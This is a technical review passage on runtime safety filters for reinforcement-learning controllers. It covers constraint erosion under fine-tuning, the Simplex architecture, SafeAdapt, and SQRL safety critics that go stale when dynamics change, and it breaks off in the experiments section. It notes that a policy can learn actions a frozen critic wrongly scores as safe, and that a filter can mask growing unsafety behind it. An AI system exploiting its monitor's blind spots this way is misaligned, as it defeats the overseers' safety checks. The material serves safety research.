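# Separate safety filters for policies that keep learning: when they preserve constraints and when they go out of date

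## Why keep the constraints outside the policy being trained

A safety filter sits between a controller and the machine it drives. It checks each action the controller proposes, lets the harmless ones through and changes the rest. Engineers have put such filters on drones, cars and walking robots. These filters are of particular interest when the controller keeps learning, because a controller that has learned to avoid collisions can stop avoiding them after further training for another purpose. That training does not change a filter that is kept out of it, though the filter can still be wrong for other reasons.

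### Reinforcement learning and expected cost

Reinforcement learning trains a controller by trial and error. At each time step, the controller receives the *state* (such as a car's position and speed) and chooses an *action* (such as a brake setting). The *dynamics* are the rule that gives the next state from the current state and action. This rule depends on the machine and its surroundings, and the controller cannot change it. The *reward* is a number that measures how well the task is going. The *policy* is the mapping from states to actions, usually a neural network, and training adjusts the network's weights so that the policy collects more reward over time. *Fine-tuning* means training a working policy further, often for a new reward or in new conditions.

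The usual way to add safety is the constrained Markov decision process, which Coursey, Diaz-Gonzalez and colleagues (2026), in *Safe Continual Reinforcement Learning in Non-stationary Environments*, set out compactly. Each state and action carries a cost c as well as a reward r, and the policy should

maximise E[ Σ γᵗ r(sₜ, aₜ) ] subject to E[ Σ γᵗ c(sₜ, aₜ) ] ≤ d.

Here γ is a discount factor below 1 that gives later steps less weight, and d is the largest expected cost the designer will tolerate. The limit applies to an average. Suppose a crash costs 1 and ends the run, nothing else costs anything, and d is 0.01. Ignoring the discount, a policy that crashes in one run out of a hundred exactly meets the limit. In *Provably Optimal Reinforcement Learning under Safety Filtering*, Oh, Nguyen and colleagues (2025) object that this formulation can permit rare catastrophes. In *A Survey and Tutorial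 of Reinforcement Learning Methods in Process Systems Engineering*, Bloor, del Rio Chanona and colleagues (2025) grant that expectations suit algorithms that learn from samples, but consider them insufficient for most engineering systems. How much this matters depends on the machine. In *The Safety Filter*, a review of the field, Hsu, Hu and Fisac (2023) would accept sufficiently rare failures from a robot vacuum cleaner but hold self-driving cars to a stricter standard.

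The second difficulty, which a tighter limit does not fix, is that the same weights in a single policy produce both the task behaviour and the caution. If the designer fine-tunes on reward alone, nothing in the update protects the caution, and it may wear away (called *erosion* here). Keeping the cost in the objective helps, but training then has to reach a new balance between reward and cost, and the policy can break the constraint in the meantime. Coursey and colleagues found that when the dynamics also change, existing methods generally failed to maintain the constraints and retain earlier skills at the same time.

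### What a filter consists of

The alternative begins by stating the forbidden outcomes separately from the task. The *failure set* contains the states that the system must never enter, such as collisions or falls. A system outside this set may still be unable to avoid entering it, as in Hsu and colleagues' example of a drone flying at an obstacle too fast to turn away. A *safe set* therefore contains no failure states, and from every state in it some sequence of actions keeps the system inside it forever. Small safe sets are easy to find. For example, a robot among fixed obstacles can stay in one by standing still, but then it does no work. The largest safe set is the useful one, but for most robots nobody can compute it exactly. Numerical methods that solve for it on a grid become impractical beyond about six continuous state variables.

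A filter has three parts: a monitor, a fallback controller and a rule for intervening. The monitor judges whether a proposed action would leave the system in a safe state. In learned systems it is often a *safety critic*, a function trained to score a state and action by the risk of a future violation or by the margin from one. The fallback controller can keep the system safe, and is called a *recovery policy* when it steers the system back from danger. The simplest intervention rule switches to the fallback whenever the proposed action fails the check. Another rule looks for the permitted action closest to the proposed one. *Unified Overview of Safety Certificate Functions* (Wang, Cohen and colleagues, 2026) notes that switching interferes least often in principle, but can produce jerky motion when the controller keeps pressing against the boundary, while choosing the closest permitted action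 gives smoother motion.

At each step, the sensors report the state, and the *task policy*, which is being trained for reward, proposes an action. The monitor scores the action, and the filter either passes it on or executes a different one, which counts as an *override*. The machine then moves.

Hsu and colleagues prove that a separate filter can keep a system safe under two conditions. The fallback must be able to keep the system safe from its starting state, and the filter must only allow actions after which the fallback could still do so, whatever disturbance occurs within the assumed bounds. The fallback is then available at the next step and, by the same reasoning, at every later step. The filter may never need to use the fallback, but it must preserve the option. The proof assumes nothing about the task policy, so it holds even if that policy is half-trained or damaged by fine-tuning.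 Oh and colleagues add that, with fixed dynamics and an ideal filter, keeping the two separate need not reduce task performance in the long run.

### A car approaching a wall

A car travels at speed v towards a wall at distance d, and its brakes can slow it by at most b metres per second every second. The failure set is contact with the wall. The condition d > 0 does not describe a safe set, because a car one metre from the wall at motorway speed satisfies it but cannot stop in time. *Backup Control Barrier Functions* (2021) gives a similar example of a mass moving along a line, where inertia can carry the mass past the limit however hard the controller pushes back.

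Stopping at full braking takes v/b seconds, at an average speed of v/2, so the car covers v²/(2b) on the way. It is safe only if

d ≥ v²/(2b).

The fallback is full braking. At a speed of v = 10 m/s and a braking deceleration of b = 8 m/s², the car needs 100/16 = 6.25 m to stop. If it has a distance d available, then m = d − v²/(2b) is the space left in front of the bumper after an emergency stop. This margin is an exact safety critic for this car, because the car can still stop in time when m is positive and cannot when m is negative.

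Suppose the filter checks ten times a second. The car is 8 m from the wall at 10 m/s, and the task policy proposes to hold that speed. After a tenth of a second the car would be 7 m away, more than the 6.25 m it needs to stop, so the filter passes the action. The policy then proposes the same action again. This would leave the car 6 m away, which is too close, so the filter overrides the policy and brakes fully. After a tenth of a second of braking, the car is 6.04 m away at 9.2 m/s and needs 5.29 m to stop. The margin m is still 0.75 m, as it was before the override. Full braking reduces the distance to the wall and the distance needed to stop by the same amount, so the car can still stop in time.

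Suppose the reward changes from favouring a gentle ride to favouring short journeys. Fine-tuning will probably produce a policy that holds its speed for longer, and perhaps one that accelerates at 7 m from the wall. But the reward does not appear in d ≥ v²/(2b), so fine-tuning does not change the 6.25 m limit. The filter may override the policy more often, making the ride less comfortable and reducing the policy's reward, but the car does not hit the wall.

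Rain then halves b to 4 m/s². A drop this large is ordinary, since The Highway Code's *Driving in adverse weather conditions (226 to 237)* tells British drivers to expect stopping distances at least twice as long in the wet. The true limit at 10 m/s is now 100/8 = 12.5 m, but the filter still uses 6.25 m.

| Distance from the wall at 10 m/s | Filter with the dry-road limit | Full braking from here, dry road | Full braking from here, wet road |
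|---|---|---|---|
| 15 m | passes the car | stops 8.75 m short | stops 2.5 m short |
| 10 m | passes the car | stops 3.75 m short | hits the wall at about 4.5 m/s |
| 6.25 m | brakes fully | stops at the wall | hits the wall at about 7.1 m/s |

The impact speeds come from √(v² − 2bd). In the middle row, the car is 10 m from the wall and can no longer stop, but the filter computes a margin of 3.75 m. The impact speed of 4.5 m/s assumes that the car brakes at once. If the task policy holds its speed, the filter intervenes only near 6.25 m and the car hits the wall at about 7 m/s. This happens even though nobody has changed the filter's parameters or fine-tuned the policy badly. The filter is *frozen*, meaning that its parameters stay fixed while the policy learns, and the rain has made it *stale*, meaning that its judgements no longer match the present dynamics.

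The filter could store b = 4 from the start. It would then be safe in both kinds of weather, but the car could not travel at 10 m/s within 12.5 m of the wall, even on a dry day. Engineers do something similar when they design for every disturbance up to a stated bound, and the guarantee holds up to that bound. *A Safe and Efficient Control Strategy for a Weakly Instrumented Wheeled Loader* proves that a 2026 filter for a wheeled loader always leaves the machine able to stop before an obstacle, as long as the mismatch between model and machine stays within a set margin. For the car, ice with b = 1 would require 50 m, and a filter built for ice would make the car nearly useless in town. A filter can also go out of date harmlessly. With better tyres, the car could stop in a shorter distance, and the old filter would only brake sooner than necessary.

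The example leaves out the time a system takes to respond. *Vision Zero* (2019), which derives safe following distances for automated driving, adds the distance the car covers in that time. At a steady 10 m/s, a half-second response time adds 5 m, nearly as much as the dry braking distance.

Changes to the task policy, like rain, can make a safety component go out of date. Suppose engineers train a critic on recordings of a task policy that always brakes at 8 m/s² when it nears a wall. The critic will learn that being 10 m from the wall at 10 m/s is safe, which is true of that policy. If the engineers then fine-tune the policy for comfort so that it never brakes harder than 2 m/s², it will need 25 m to stop. The critic's score at 10 m will then be wrong as a forecast of what the policy will do, even though the road and brakes haven't changed. The formula v²/(2b) avoids this problem because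 it describes what the brakes can do, and the filter applies them itself. A learned critic's score may describe the outcome under either the task policy or the filter's braking, so it matters which controller the score assumes.

### The Simplex architecture

Control engineers developed this separation well before anyone applied it to neural networks. Sha, Rajkumar and Gagliardi (1995), in *A Software Architecture for Dependable and Evolvable Industrial Computing Systems*, wanted factories and defence systems to be able to install new control software without stopping. Running copies on several computers and taking a majority vote did not help, because an upgrade to a minority of the computers has no effect and a faulty upgrade to the majority brings the system down. Their Simplex architecture instead kept a trusted safety controller beside the upgradable one and monitored the state of the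 plant, which they divided into operational states, mishap states that cause damage, and hazardous states in between. Sha's rule, in the later *Integrate Mixed-Criticality Components with Formalized Architectural Patterns*, was to reject a command that might lead to instability and otherwise allow it. The group demonstrated the design by balancing an inverted pendulum and inviting the audience to insert bugs of their choice into the running control software; by their account, the changes could improve the control but not degrade it. Seto, Krogh and colleagues (1998), in *The simplex architecture for safe on-line control system upgrades*, applied the design to a process in semiconductor manufacturing. Sha also saw the principle in the Boeing 777, whose newer and more complex controller should stay within the range of flight that a second controller, based on the older 747's control laws, can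 stabilise. A safety filter around a policy that keeps learning is close to this arrangement, with a training algorithm supplying the upgrades instead of a programmer.

Simplex also had the weakness of the car on the wet road. *RSimplex* (Wang, Hovakimyan and Sha, 2018) points out that the designers of Simplex computed the safe region from a given model of the physics, so damage to the machine can invalidate it. The paper's example is the same pendulum, mounted on a cart whose damaged wheels increase the friction. Even if the software has no faults and the switching rule works as intended, the region was computed for the undamaged cart and may no longer be safe.

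*Confidence-Modulated Safety Filtering for End-to-End Policies* (2026) defines a filter's *operational design domain*, a term borrowed from self-driving cars, as the assumptions under which its monitor is valid, including those about the dynamics, the range of disturbances and the perception system. The reward is not among them, so a filter can remain valid when the task changes. The domain is harder to determine for learned filters, because a neural critic usually comes without a proof and its designers may not know exactly which assumptions its training data built in.

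For any system of this kind, we therefore need to ask separately when keeping the safety component apart from the task policy prevents the loss of constraints during fine-tuning, and when that component becomes wrong because of a change in the dynamics or in the controller it was computed for.

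## What happens to constraints when a single policy is fine-tuned

When one network learns both to perform a task and to do it safely, further training can make it less safe even if the safety rule stays the same. This has happened in experiments on simulated robots, grid worlds and language models. Keeping important weights near their old values, the usual remedy for forgetting, does not reliably prevent it.

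### How a reward update can raise cost

Training moves a network's weights in small steps along a *gradient*, the direction that improves some quantity fastest. Let g_r be the gradient that raises expected reward and g_c the gradient that lowers expected cost. A step of size η along g_r changes the expected cost by approximately

−η (g_r · g_c).

If the angle between the gradients is below 90°, their dot product is positive and the reward step also lowers the cost. If the angle is above 90°, the dot product is negative and the reward step raises the cost. *Safe Continual Domain Adaptation after Sim2Real Transfer of Reinforcement Learning Policies* (Josifovski, Gu and colleagues, 2025) calls this second case a gradient conflict. The car approaching a wall has a gradient conflict as soon as the reward favours short journeys, because braking later earns more reward but leaves less room to stop.

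One method trains a policy in simulation and then adapts it on a real robot arm, comparing the measured cost with a band around the permitted limit. The update follows only the cost gradient, g_c, when the cost is above the band, and only the reward gradient, g_r, when it is below. Inside the band, the update combines the two gradients, and if they conflict, it first removes from each the part that opposes the other. Because reward alone drives the updates below the band, the policy can lose some of its caution before the cost gets close enough to the limit for the algorithm to respond. On the real arm, the researchers tightened the limit to a tenth of its value in simulation to reduce unsafe exploration.

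A safe policy also produces little data about violations. In the arm experiment, the cost is zero unless a joint reaches a preset rotation limit, which ends the episode. Each update on the real arm uses ten episodes. If the arm stays within its limits in all ten, every recorded cost is zero and the batch contains no example of a violation. A learned cost critic can compensate for a while, but in this method the critic keeps training on the same recent data.

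Designers often multiply the cost C by a fixed weight β and subtract the result from the reward r, so the policy maximises r − βC. If β is 5 and each step over a speed limit has a cost of 1, speeding is worthwhile whenever it adds more than 5 units of reward per step. A weight that deters violations in one task may therefore be too small in a task with larger rewards, or so large in another that the policy stops attempting it.

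### Remembering a task without staying safe

Elastic weight consolidation (EWC) is a widely used method for reducing forgetting. After the network has learned task A, the algorithm stores its weights θ* and estimates how important each one was. While training on task B, it minimises

L(θ) = L_B(θ) + (λ/2) Σᵢ Fᵢ (θᵢ − θᵢ*)².

L_B is the loss on the new task and λ sets the strength of the penalty. Fᵢ, the importance of weight i, is the average squared gradient of the log-probability of the policy's actions with respect to that weight. It is large when a small change in the weight would noticeably change the policy's actions. The penalty pulls each weight back toward its old value, and pulls harder on the important ones. But Fᵢ measures a weight's influence on actions whether or not those actions are safe, so the penalty preserves unsafe behavior as strongly as safe behavior.

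*On the Design of Safe Continual RL Methods for Control* (Coursey, Quinones-Grueiro and Biswas, 2025) measured the consequences on two simulated robots, the two-legged HalfCheetah and the four-legged Ant. Each robot earns reward for running forward and incurs a cost for exceeding a fixed speed. Every million training steps, the researchers removed the robot's front or back legs or restored them, so the policy repeatedly had to relearn how to move and then readapt to the intact body. They added EWC to proximal policy optimisation (PPO), a standard algorithm that limits how far each update moves the policy. They compared this with constrained policy optimisation (CPO), which seeks the best update whose estimated expected cost stays within a limit.

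On the intact HalfCheetah, PPO with EWC forgot less than CPO. Its reward fell by an average of 26% between leaving the intact body and returning to it, compared with 47% for CPO. But its total cost was 25,044, about 32 times CPO's 787. Its final reward was more than twice CPO's because it ran as fast as it could.

These numbers show that a policy can remember a task without staying safe, but they are weak evidence that fine-tuning erodes constraints. PPO with EWC never received a cost signal, so it had not learned the speed limit in the first place. Safe EWC, the researchers' own variant, adds that signal by subtracting five times the cost from the reward. On the intact HalfCheetah, it cut the total cost to 680, slightly below CPO's, and reduced forgetting to 20%.

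### When the task changes but the safety rule does not

In 2026, Coursey and colleagues extended the comparison to eight methods and a third environment, Safe Continual World. A simulated arm learns to close a tap, push a button and close a drawer, then repeats the sequence. A coffee mug stands between the arm and its goal. The reward changes with each task, but the cost at each step is always the mug's tilt in degrees. The table gives averages over tasks and five training runs; costs are comparable only within a column.

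| Method | HalfCheetah: reward | HalfCheetah: cost | Ant: reward | Ant: cost | Arm: success | Arm: cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| PPO | 2,079 | 7,368 | 3,282 | 9,181 | 89% | 112,210 |
| PPO with EWC | 2,037 | 6,423 | 3,645 | 11,062 | 88% | 130,253 |
| CPO | 1,536 | 496 | 2,709 | 886 | 85% | 68,818 |
| Safe EWC | 1,631 | 393 | 2,690 | 312 | 14% | 25,014 |

Adding EWC to PPO did not make the robots reliably safer, and the average cost went up on the Ant and the arm. The differences are small compared with the variation between runs and tasks, especially for the arm, where the standard deviation exceeds the average for every method in the table except Safe EWC. The large, consistent reductions in cost on the two runners came from methods that used the cost in training.

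The clearest sign of erosion appeared when the arm switched from the tap to the button. CPO's cost jumped, although the mug was still there and the arm still had to avoid tipping it. This first jump could be a failure to generalise, since the arm had never reached for the button and might not have learned to avoid the mug on that route. But the cost jumped again when the arm later returned to the button, even though it had already trained on that task for a full period. Coursey and colleagues conclude that CPO forgets the constraint when the reward changes. This fits the second jump well, but the reward and the objects on the table changed together, so the experiment cannot separate their effects.

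An average over the finished policy would hide such a jump. In *Who Improves the Robot?*, a survey of self-improving robots, Zhou, Yang and colleagues (2026) recommend testing safety immediately after each update and again when the robot returns to earlier conditions.

Safe EWC showed no such jump, but it succeeded in only 14% of attempts and never closed the drawer, and an arm that doesn't complete its task has fewer chances to knock over a mug. On the button task, where it succeeded most often, Safe EWC accumulated about five times CPO's cost over all of training. Its advantage is more convincing on the two runners, where it matched CPO's reward at a lower cost.

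Two further attempts to protect safety inside the weights also failed. One of them, Cost-Fisher EWC, reduces the importance of a weight when the actions it influenced were costly, so that later training can overwrite unsafe behaviour more easily. On the HalfCheetah its total cost was 6,294, almost the same as ordinary EWC's. Even when unsafe behaviour is easier to overwrite, it may not be replaced by safe behaviour, because the reward still favours running fast.

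The other attempt added the cost penalty directly to the training loss. The reward, forgetting and cost then matched those of PPO with EWC and no cost term to the last printed digit. Coursey and colleagues suggest that the penalty was too weak relative to the other terms, but the exact match points to a simpler cause. The measured cost is probably a constant by the time the algorithm computes an update, and adding a constant to a loss does not change its gradient. Subtracting the cost from the reward does have an effect, because it changes which actions the algorithm reinforces.

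Language models allow a cleaner test, because researchers can first train a model for safety and then fine-tune it on harmless material. In *Robust Policy Optimization to Prevent Catastrophic Forgetting*, Sabbaghi, Pappas and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned several safety-trained Qwen and Mistral models on school mathematics problems. The models' safety scores fell as their output probabilities moved further from those of the starting model, though larger models lost less. The researchers then changed the original safety training to maximise the lowest average reward among all policies within a set distance of the current one, instead of the current policy's reward alone. This slowed the loss of safety but did not stop it, and the later learning was not weakened. After fine-tuning, a Mistral model trained this way scored 56.2% on the mathematics test, against 55.5% for one trained in the ordinary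 way. The method offers no guarantee for a particular fine-tuned model.

### Certifying a region of the policy's own parameters

*SAFEADAPT* (Anisimov, Belardinelli and Wicker, 2026) guarantees, without a separate filter, that a fine-tuned policy stays safe on the old task. The method finds a region around the current weights in which every policy is safe on that task, then keeps fine-tuning inside that region. It is the main alternative to separating safety from the task policy.

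The method starts with a function that labels an action unsafe in a state if it could lead to a forbidden state at the next step. In Frozen Lake, a grid world where an agent crosses ice with holes in it, moving into a hole is unsafe. A state is *safety-critical* if at least one of its available actions is unsafe. The policy counts as safe if its most probable action is safe in every safety-critical state.

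Requiring the most probable action to be safe is awkward to optimise because the most probable action can switch abruptly. SafeAdapt replaces this requirement with a stricter condition that varies smoothly. If a state has n safe actions, their combined probability must exceed n/(n + 1). At least one safe action then has a probability above 1/(n + 1), while all the unsafe actions together have less than that. For example, on a square with three safe moves and one move into a hole, the safe moves must have a combined probability above 75%. The most likely safe move then has more than 25% and the move into the hole has less than 25%, so the agent's most probable move is safe.

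The next step is to find how far the weights can move without breaking this condition. SafeAdapt gives each weight an interval centred on its current value, and together these intervals form a box in parameter space. It makes the box as large as it can while checking that even the worst policy inside it meets the condition. To check this, it passes the intervals through the network layer by layer, which gives upper and lower bounds on the score of every action. The bounds hold for every network in the box, but they are pessimistic, and more so in deeper networks. Anisimov and colleagues call the certified box a *Rashomon set*.

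Fine-tuning on the new task then uses projected gradient descent. After each ordinary PPO step, the algorithm moves any weight that has left its interval back to the nearest endpoint. This keeps every weight within its interval regardless of the new reward, whereas EWC only penalizes weight changes, and a large enough reward can outweigh that penalty.

Anisimov and colleagues trained policies that were safe in every safety-critical state of one Frozen Lake map, then fine-tuned them on a map with the holes in different places. Because each policy was shown to behave safely on the first map before fine-tuning, any later loss of that behaviour is erosion. The table gives averages over ten training runs on a four-by-four grid.

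| Policy | Old map: critical states handled safely | Old map: safe episodes | Old map: reward | New map: reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before fine-tuning | 100% | 100% | 1.00 | 0.00 |
| Unconstrained PPO | 88% | 10% | 0.00 | 1.00 |
| PPO with EWC | 94% | 60% | 0.30 | 1.00 |
| SafeAdapt | 100% | 100% | 0.90 | 1.00 |

Unconstrained fine-tuning made the policy choose unsafe actions in only 12% of the critical states, but 90% of episodes became unsafe because a single wrong move on the agent's usual route leads into a hole. This happened even though the network's input included a label for the current map, so it could in principle have learned the new map without changing its behaviour on the old one.

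In the other environment, Poisoned Apple, the agent collects good apples and avoids poisoned ones. After fine-tuning, both unconstrained PPO and EWC acted safely in only 93% of the old task's critical states, yet all their episodes on that task were safe because the agents did not visit the states where they would now choose wrongly. A test that counted only violations would have missed the change. SafeAdapt again acted safely in all the critical states, and it matched unconstrained PPO's reward on the new task.

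The guarantee modestly reduced performance on larger maps. On an eight-by-eight lake, SafeAdapt reached the new map's goal in 88% of runs, while unconstrained PPO and EWC always reached it. The box is not guaranteed to contain a good policy for the new task, and is less likely to contain one the more the two tasks differ. The method also needs a finite list of safety-critical states, so it suits a grid world but not a robot with continuous positions and speeds. Its labels account for only one step ahead, which is enough on a grid without momentum. For the car near a wall, the designer would have to include the stopping distance in the labels.

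The most important limit is that the certificate covers only the old task. SafeAdapt computes its box from the old holes alone, so the agent may fall into the new ones as often as an unconstrained agent while it learns where they are. Even on the old map, the guarantee assumes that the agent always takes its most probable action, but PPO samples actions at random during training to explore. If the holes on the old map moved, the certificate would go out of date, as a frozen filter does.

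Anisimov and colleagues object that a runtime filter can mask the loss of safe behaviour instead of preventing it. The policy behind the filter may become dangerous without anyone noticing until the filter fails or someone removes it. Zhou and colleagues share the concern and want logs to distinguish proposed actions from executed ones, which would make a growing number of overrides visible. This risk is a good reason to monitor the policy as well, but a weaker reason to give up the filter, because as long as the filter is correct, a policy that becomes less safe leads to more overrides rather than more accidents.

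When a robot must learn a new task on real hardware, falls during learning matter at least as much as safety on the old task. A filter with a map of the holes in the new task could block those falls from the first training step, whatever actions the policy proposed. Someone would have to supply that map, unless a safety critic trained on an earlier task was still accurate on the new one.

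## A safety critic carried from one task to the next

A robot can learn a safety critic by failing where failures do little harm, for example in a simulator or at low speed with a person standing by. *Learning to be Safe* (Srinivasan, Eysenbach and colleagues, 2020) is an early paper on this idea. Its method, safety Q-functions for reinforcement learning (SQRL), trains a safety critic on one task and uses it to reject risky actions while the policy learns another. Other researchers had already trained safety functions and backup policies for learning controllers, but had not tried to transfer them to a task with different rewards or dynamics.

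SQRL needs only an indicator I(s), which equals 1 if the state s is a failure, such as a fallen robot or a dropped object, and 0 otherwise. The designer does not have to describe in advance which actions are dangerous. A failure ends the episode. The two tasks share states, actions and the indicator, but their rewards, starting states and dynamics may differ.

### Scoring an action by its discounted risk

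The critic Q(s, a) estimates the chance of a later failure if the robot takes action a in state s and then follows its policy, with less weight on failures further away. It satisfies a *Bellman equation*, which defines the score at one step through the score at the next:

Q(s, a) = I(s) + (1 − I(s)) γ E[ Q(s′, a′) ].

Here s′ is the next state under the dynamics of the first task, a′ is the action the policy takes there, and γ is a safety discount between 0 and 1. A failure state scores 1, and anywhere else the score is γ times the average score at the next step. Training adjusts the critic until the two sides of the equation roughly agree on recorded transitions, so information about a fall spreads back to the actions that led to it.

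An action that is certain to lead to failure k steps later therefore scores γᵏ. By default, SQRL uses γ = 0.7 and rejects actions that score above 0.1. If the failure is six steps away, the action scores 0.118 and SQRL rejects it, but if it is seven steps away, the action scores 0.082 and passes. Srinivasan and colleagues tuned both numbers during the first phase, because tuning them on the new task would be unsafe.

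Such a short horizon can miss a crash that is already unavoidable, as the earlier car example shows. At 10 m/s on a dry road, 6 m from the wall, the car will hit the wall one second later at 2 m/s even if it brakes fully. With ten checks a second, the crash is ten steps away, so even an exact critic gives full braking a score of only 0.7¹⁰, or about 0.03. If the car is still travelling at 10 m/s, the score rises above 0.1 only within about 4.6 m of the wall, where full braking still leaves it hitting the wall at 5.2 m/s or more.

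A longer horizon also has drawbacks. In *Safe Reinforcement Learning with Receding-Horizon Safety Critic and Differentiable Action Shields*, Ju, Peters and Arenz (2026) trained a critic to predict whether a simulated four-legged robot would avoid failure over a fixed number of steps. They trained it on flat ground, then tested it on flat and uneven ground with stronger pushes. A horizon of 25 steps, or half a second, worked best. Shorter horizons gave less warning of failures that develop over several steps. A critic with a 50-step horizon was harder to train and tended to be overcautious in the new conditions.

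### Rejecting risky actions

SQRL turns the score into a filter by masking the task policy π:

π̄(a | s) ∝ π(a | s) if Q(s, a) ≤ ε, and 0 otherwise.

The threshold ε is the highest acceptable score. The masked policy π̄ never takes an action that scores above it and keeps the task policy's relative preferences among the rest. Applying this rule exactly is impractical when actions are continuous, so SQRL samples several actions from the task policy, discards those that score above the threshold and picks one of the others based on their probabilities under the policy. If every sampled action scores above the threshold, SQRL executes the one with the lowest score. In the experiments, these fallback actions typically steadied the robot but limited the reward it could earn for the rest of the episode.

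This fallback is weak because it depends on the policy the filter is meant to check. SQRL's fallback, unlike the one in Hsu and colleagues' proof, can only choose among the task policy's own proposals. Suppose fine-tuning for short journeys leaves the car with a policy that proposes hard braking one time in a hundred. A batch of twenty samples would then include hard braking only 18% of the time. In the other batches, SQRL would have to execute one of the samples even if the critic correctly scored them all as dangerous.

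*FAITH* (Zhang, Singh and colleagues, 2026) avoids this limit by training a separate network to correct the proposed action. When no action meets the safety condition, the training pushes this network toward the action with the least predicted harm, whether or not the task policy would have proposed it.

### Two phases and a partial separation

In the first phase, pre-training, the policy and the critic learn together in an environment where failures are tolerable. The policy uses soft actor-critic (SAC), a standard algorithm that rewards varied actions as well as task success, so the robot explores widely and gets into unsafe situations. SQRL alternates this with episodes in which the mask filters the robot's actions, and trains the critic on these filtered episodes. It favours actions in them that score just below the threshold, which gives the critic more data near the boundary between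 safe and unsafe.

The critic needs examples of many kinds of failure. But if it learned from everything the robot had ever done, including the random movements of early training, it would give even careful steps a high risk score, because the robot usually fell soon afterwards. The masked episodes address both problems. In one comparison on a four-legged robot, training the critic online with these episodes made falls rarer during pre-training and increased the reward during fine-tuning. Srinivasan and colleagues attribute the higher reward to a less pessimistic critic.

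In theory, the action a′ in the Bellman equation should come from the masked policy, because that is the policy that will act. But a newly initialised critic rejects most actions, so the researchers sampled a′ from the unmasked policy instead. The resulting score is closer to the risk for a robot without a filter, so it will usually overstate the risk for a robot with one. The score also depends on a particular policy's behaviour, which fine-tuning changes.

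In the second phase, the critic is fixed and the robot starts the new task with the pre-trained policy. Every action passes through the mask. The algorithm updates the policy to maximise, apart from a constant,

E[ r(s, a) − α log π(a | s) + ν (ε − Q(s, a)) ].

The first term is the new task's reward, and the second, weighted by α, encourages exploration. The third is a safety term weighted by ν, a *Lagrange multiplier* that the algorithm raises while the average score is above ε and lowers while it is below. Training changes only the policy and the two weights.

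Safety and learning are therefore only partly separate. The new reward cannot alter the critic, but the critic's score is part of the policy's objective. As a result, the policy learns to propose actions that will pass, which reduces the number of overrides, but a single network must again trade off reward against caution. Because the policy learns to favor actions with low scores, it may also find actions that the critic scores low by mistake. The mask will not catch these because it relies on the same critic.

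Other systems separate task learning from safety more fully. In Zhang and colleagues' system, the task policy learns from reward alone while acting through the filter. On a simulated humanoid walking near a protected region, the system reached a safety rate of 99.95% and kept 97% of the reward earned without a filter. *Recovery RL* (Thananjeyan, Balakrishna and colleagues, 2020) reports that a separate recovery policy achieved a better ratio of successes to violations than SQRL with the same pretrained critic.

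### The assumptions behind the safety theorem

Srinivasan and colleagues prove that every masked policy produced during fine-tuning has a discounted failure probability of at most ε. They make four assumptions for this analysis, which they do not claim hold in their experiments:

- **Accuracy:** the critic gives the true discounted failure probability for every state and action that the robot has experienced.
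- **No small risks:** the chance that an action leads directly to a failure state is either zero or greater than ε.
- **Coverage:** the pre-training data include all the states and actions that occur during fine-tuning.
- **A way out:** in every state that is not a failure, some action has a chance of leading to another state that is not a failure.

The proof depends heavily on the assumption that no action carries a small risk. If every risky action is very risky, an accurate critic can identify them all and the mask can remove them. As stated, the assumption is slightly too weak, because an action that fails at the next step with probability p may score as little as γp. With γ = 0.7 and ε = 0.1, an action with a 12% chance of immediate failure satisfies the assumption but scores only 0.084, so the mask lets it through. Requiring p to exceed ε/γ, about 14% here, would fix this.

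Noise causes a more serious problem. A robot with imprecise movements may have a 1% chance of falling at every step. With a safety discount of 0.65, which the researchers used for their navigation task, an exact critic would score this constant risk at about 0.02, far below the threshold, even though the robot has a 26% chance of falling during a 30-step episode. The discounted probability in the theorem can therefore be low even when the actual chance of a fall during an episode is high.

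The assumption that there is always a way out excludes most systems with momentum, because they can reach states where failure is unavoidable, such as a car too close to a wall to stop or a robot halfway through a fall. In effect, it treats every state outside the failure set as part of a safe set. The assumption is also too weak to ensure that the mask permits any action, because an action with only a small chance of avoiding failure satisfies it, even if the action's score is far above ε. SQRL may then be left with no permitted action and have to use its fallback, which has no guarantee.

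### Accurate estimates of the wrong dynamics

The requirements for accuracy and coverage are much harder to meet when the dynamics change. The critic's Bellman equation averages over next states under the old dynamics, so even a perfect solution describes the old task. Suppose a car is 10 m from a wall and moving at 10 m/s. A critic trained on dry roads correctly scores full braking at 0, but it gives the same score in the rain, when the car will crash. That score is wrong even though the training data can cover the state and action and the critic can be accurate in the theorem's sense.

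The guarantee carries over only if the critic is accurate under the new dynamics. The data must also include transitions from those dynamics, or from dynamics similar enough to give nearly the same scores.

A result called the simulation lemma gives a way to measure "similar enough". It bounds how much the value of a fixed policy can differ between two environments, and Lobel and Parr (2024), in *An Optimal Tightness Bound for the Simulation Lemma*, proved the tightest possible version. Let δ be the largest share of the probability over next states that the new dynamics shift to different states. If the failure states stay the same and a failure counts only once, their bound can be rescaled to

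|Q_new − Q_old| ≤ γδ / (1 − γ(1 − δ)).

In the worst case, an environment that was perfectly safe now causes a failure with probability δ at each step. For a threshold of 0.1, the formula gives the smallest change that could raise an action's correct score from 0 to the threshold while the frozen critic still scores it 0.

| Safety discount γ | Furthest certain failure that scores above 0.1 | Smallest δ that can hide a true score of 0.1 |
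|---|---|---|
| 0.7 | 6 steps away | 4.8% |
| 0.9 | 21 steps away | 1.2% |
| 0.99 | 229 steps away | 0.11% |

A short horizon makes the critic more tolerant of changed dynamics, but the critic then misses failures that take longer to develop. With γ = 0.99, even a shift of about one part in a thousand could invalidate a score.

These are worst cases, and most changes will do less harm. The measure δ is also a poor fit for many robots. In a simulator without randomness, extra friction that moves every footstep by a millimetre shifts all the probability to different next states. This makes δ equal to 1, so the bound allows an error of 0.7, although the robot may walk just as safely as before. We therefore cannot use the lemma to judge whether a given change in friction matters.

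Coverage can fail even if the dynamics stay the same, because a robot that runs faster will reach new combinations of posture and speed. Srinivasan and colleagues left unfamiliar inputs to future work. Ju and colleagues train several critics and give more weight to the pessimistic ones. The critics' scores differed more in conditions unlike the training data, so disagreement is a useful warning. It would be less useful on the wet road if the critics received only the car's position and speed. Those inputs look the same as on a dry road, so critics trained on dry-road data could all give the same wrong score.

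Luo, Balakrishna and colleagues (2021) study this kind of hidden change in *MESA*. They point out that the same states still count as violations, but the behaviour that leads to them may be very different. For example, wear in a robot's joint may not show up in its observations until the robot has moved for a while.

### The bridge, the quadruped and the cube

Srinivasan and colleagues tested SQRL on three simulated problems. In the first, an agent with noisy movements must reach a goal on a flat map. The shortest route crosses a narrow bridge between two lava pits, and a longer one goes around them. All the methods they compared learned the task well, but only SQRL was safe while learning. Its agent fell into the lava in about 1% of cases.

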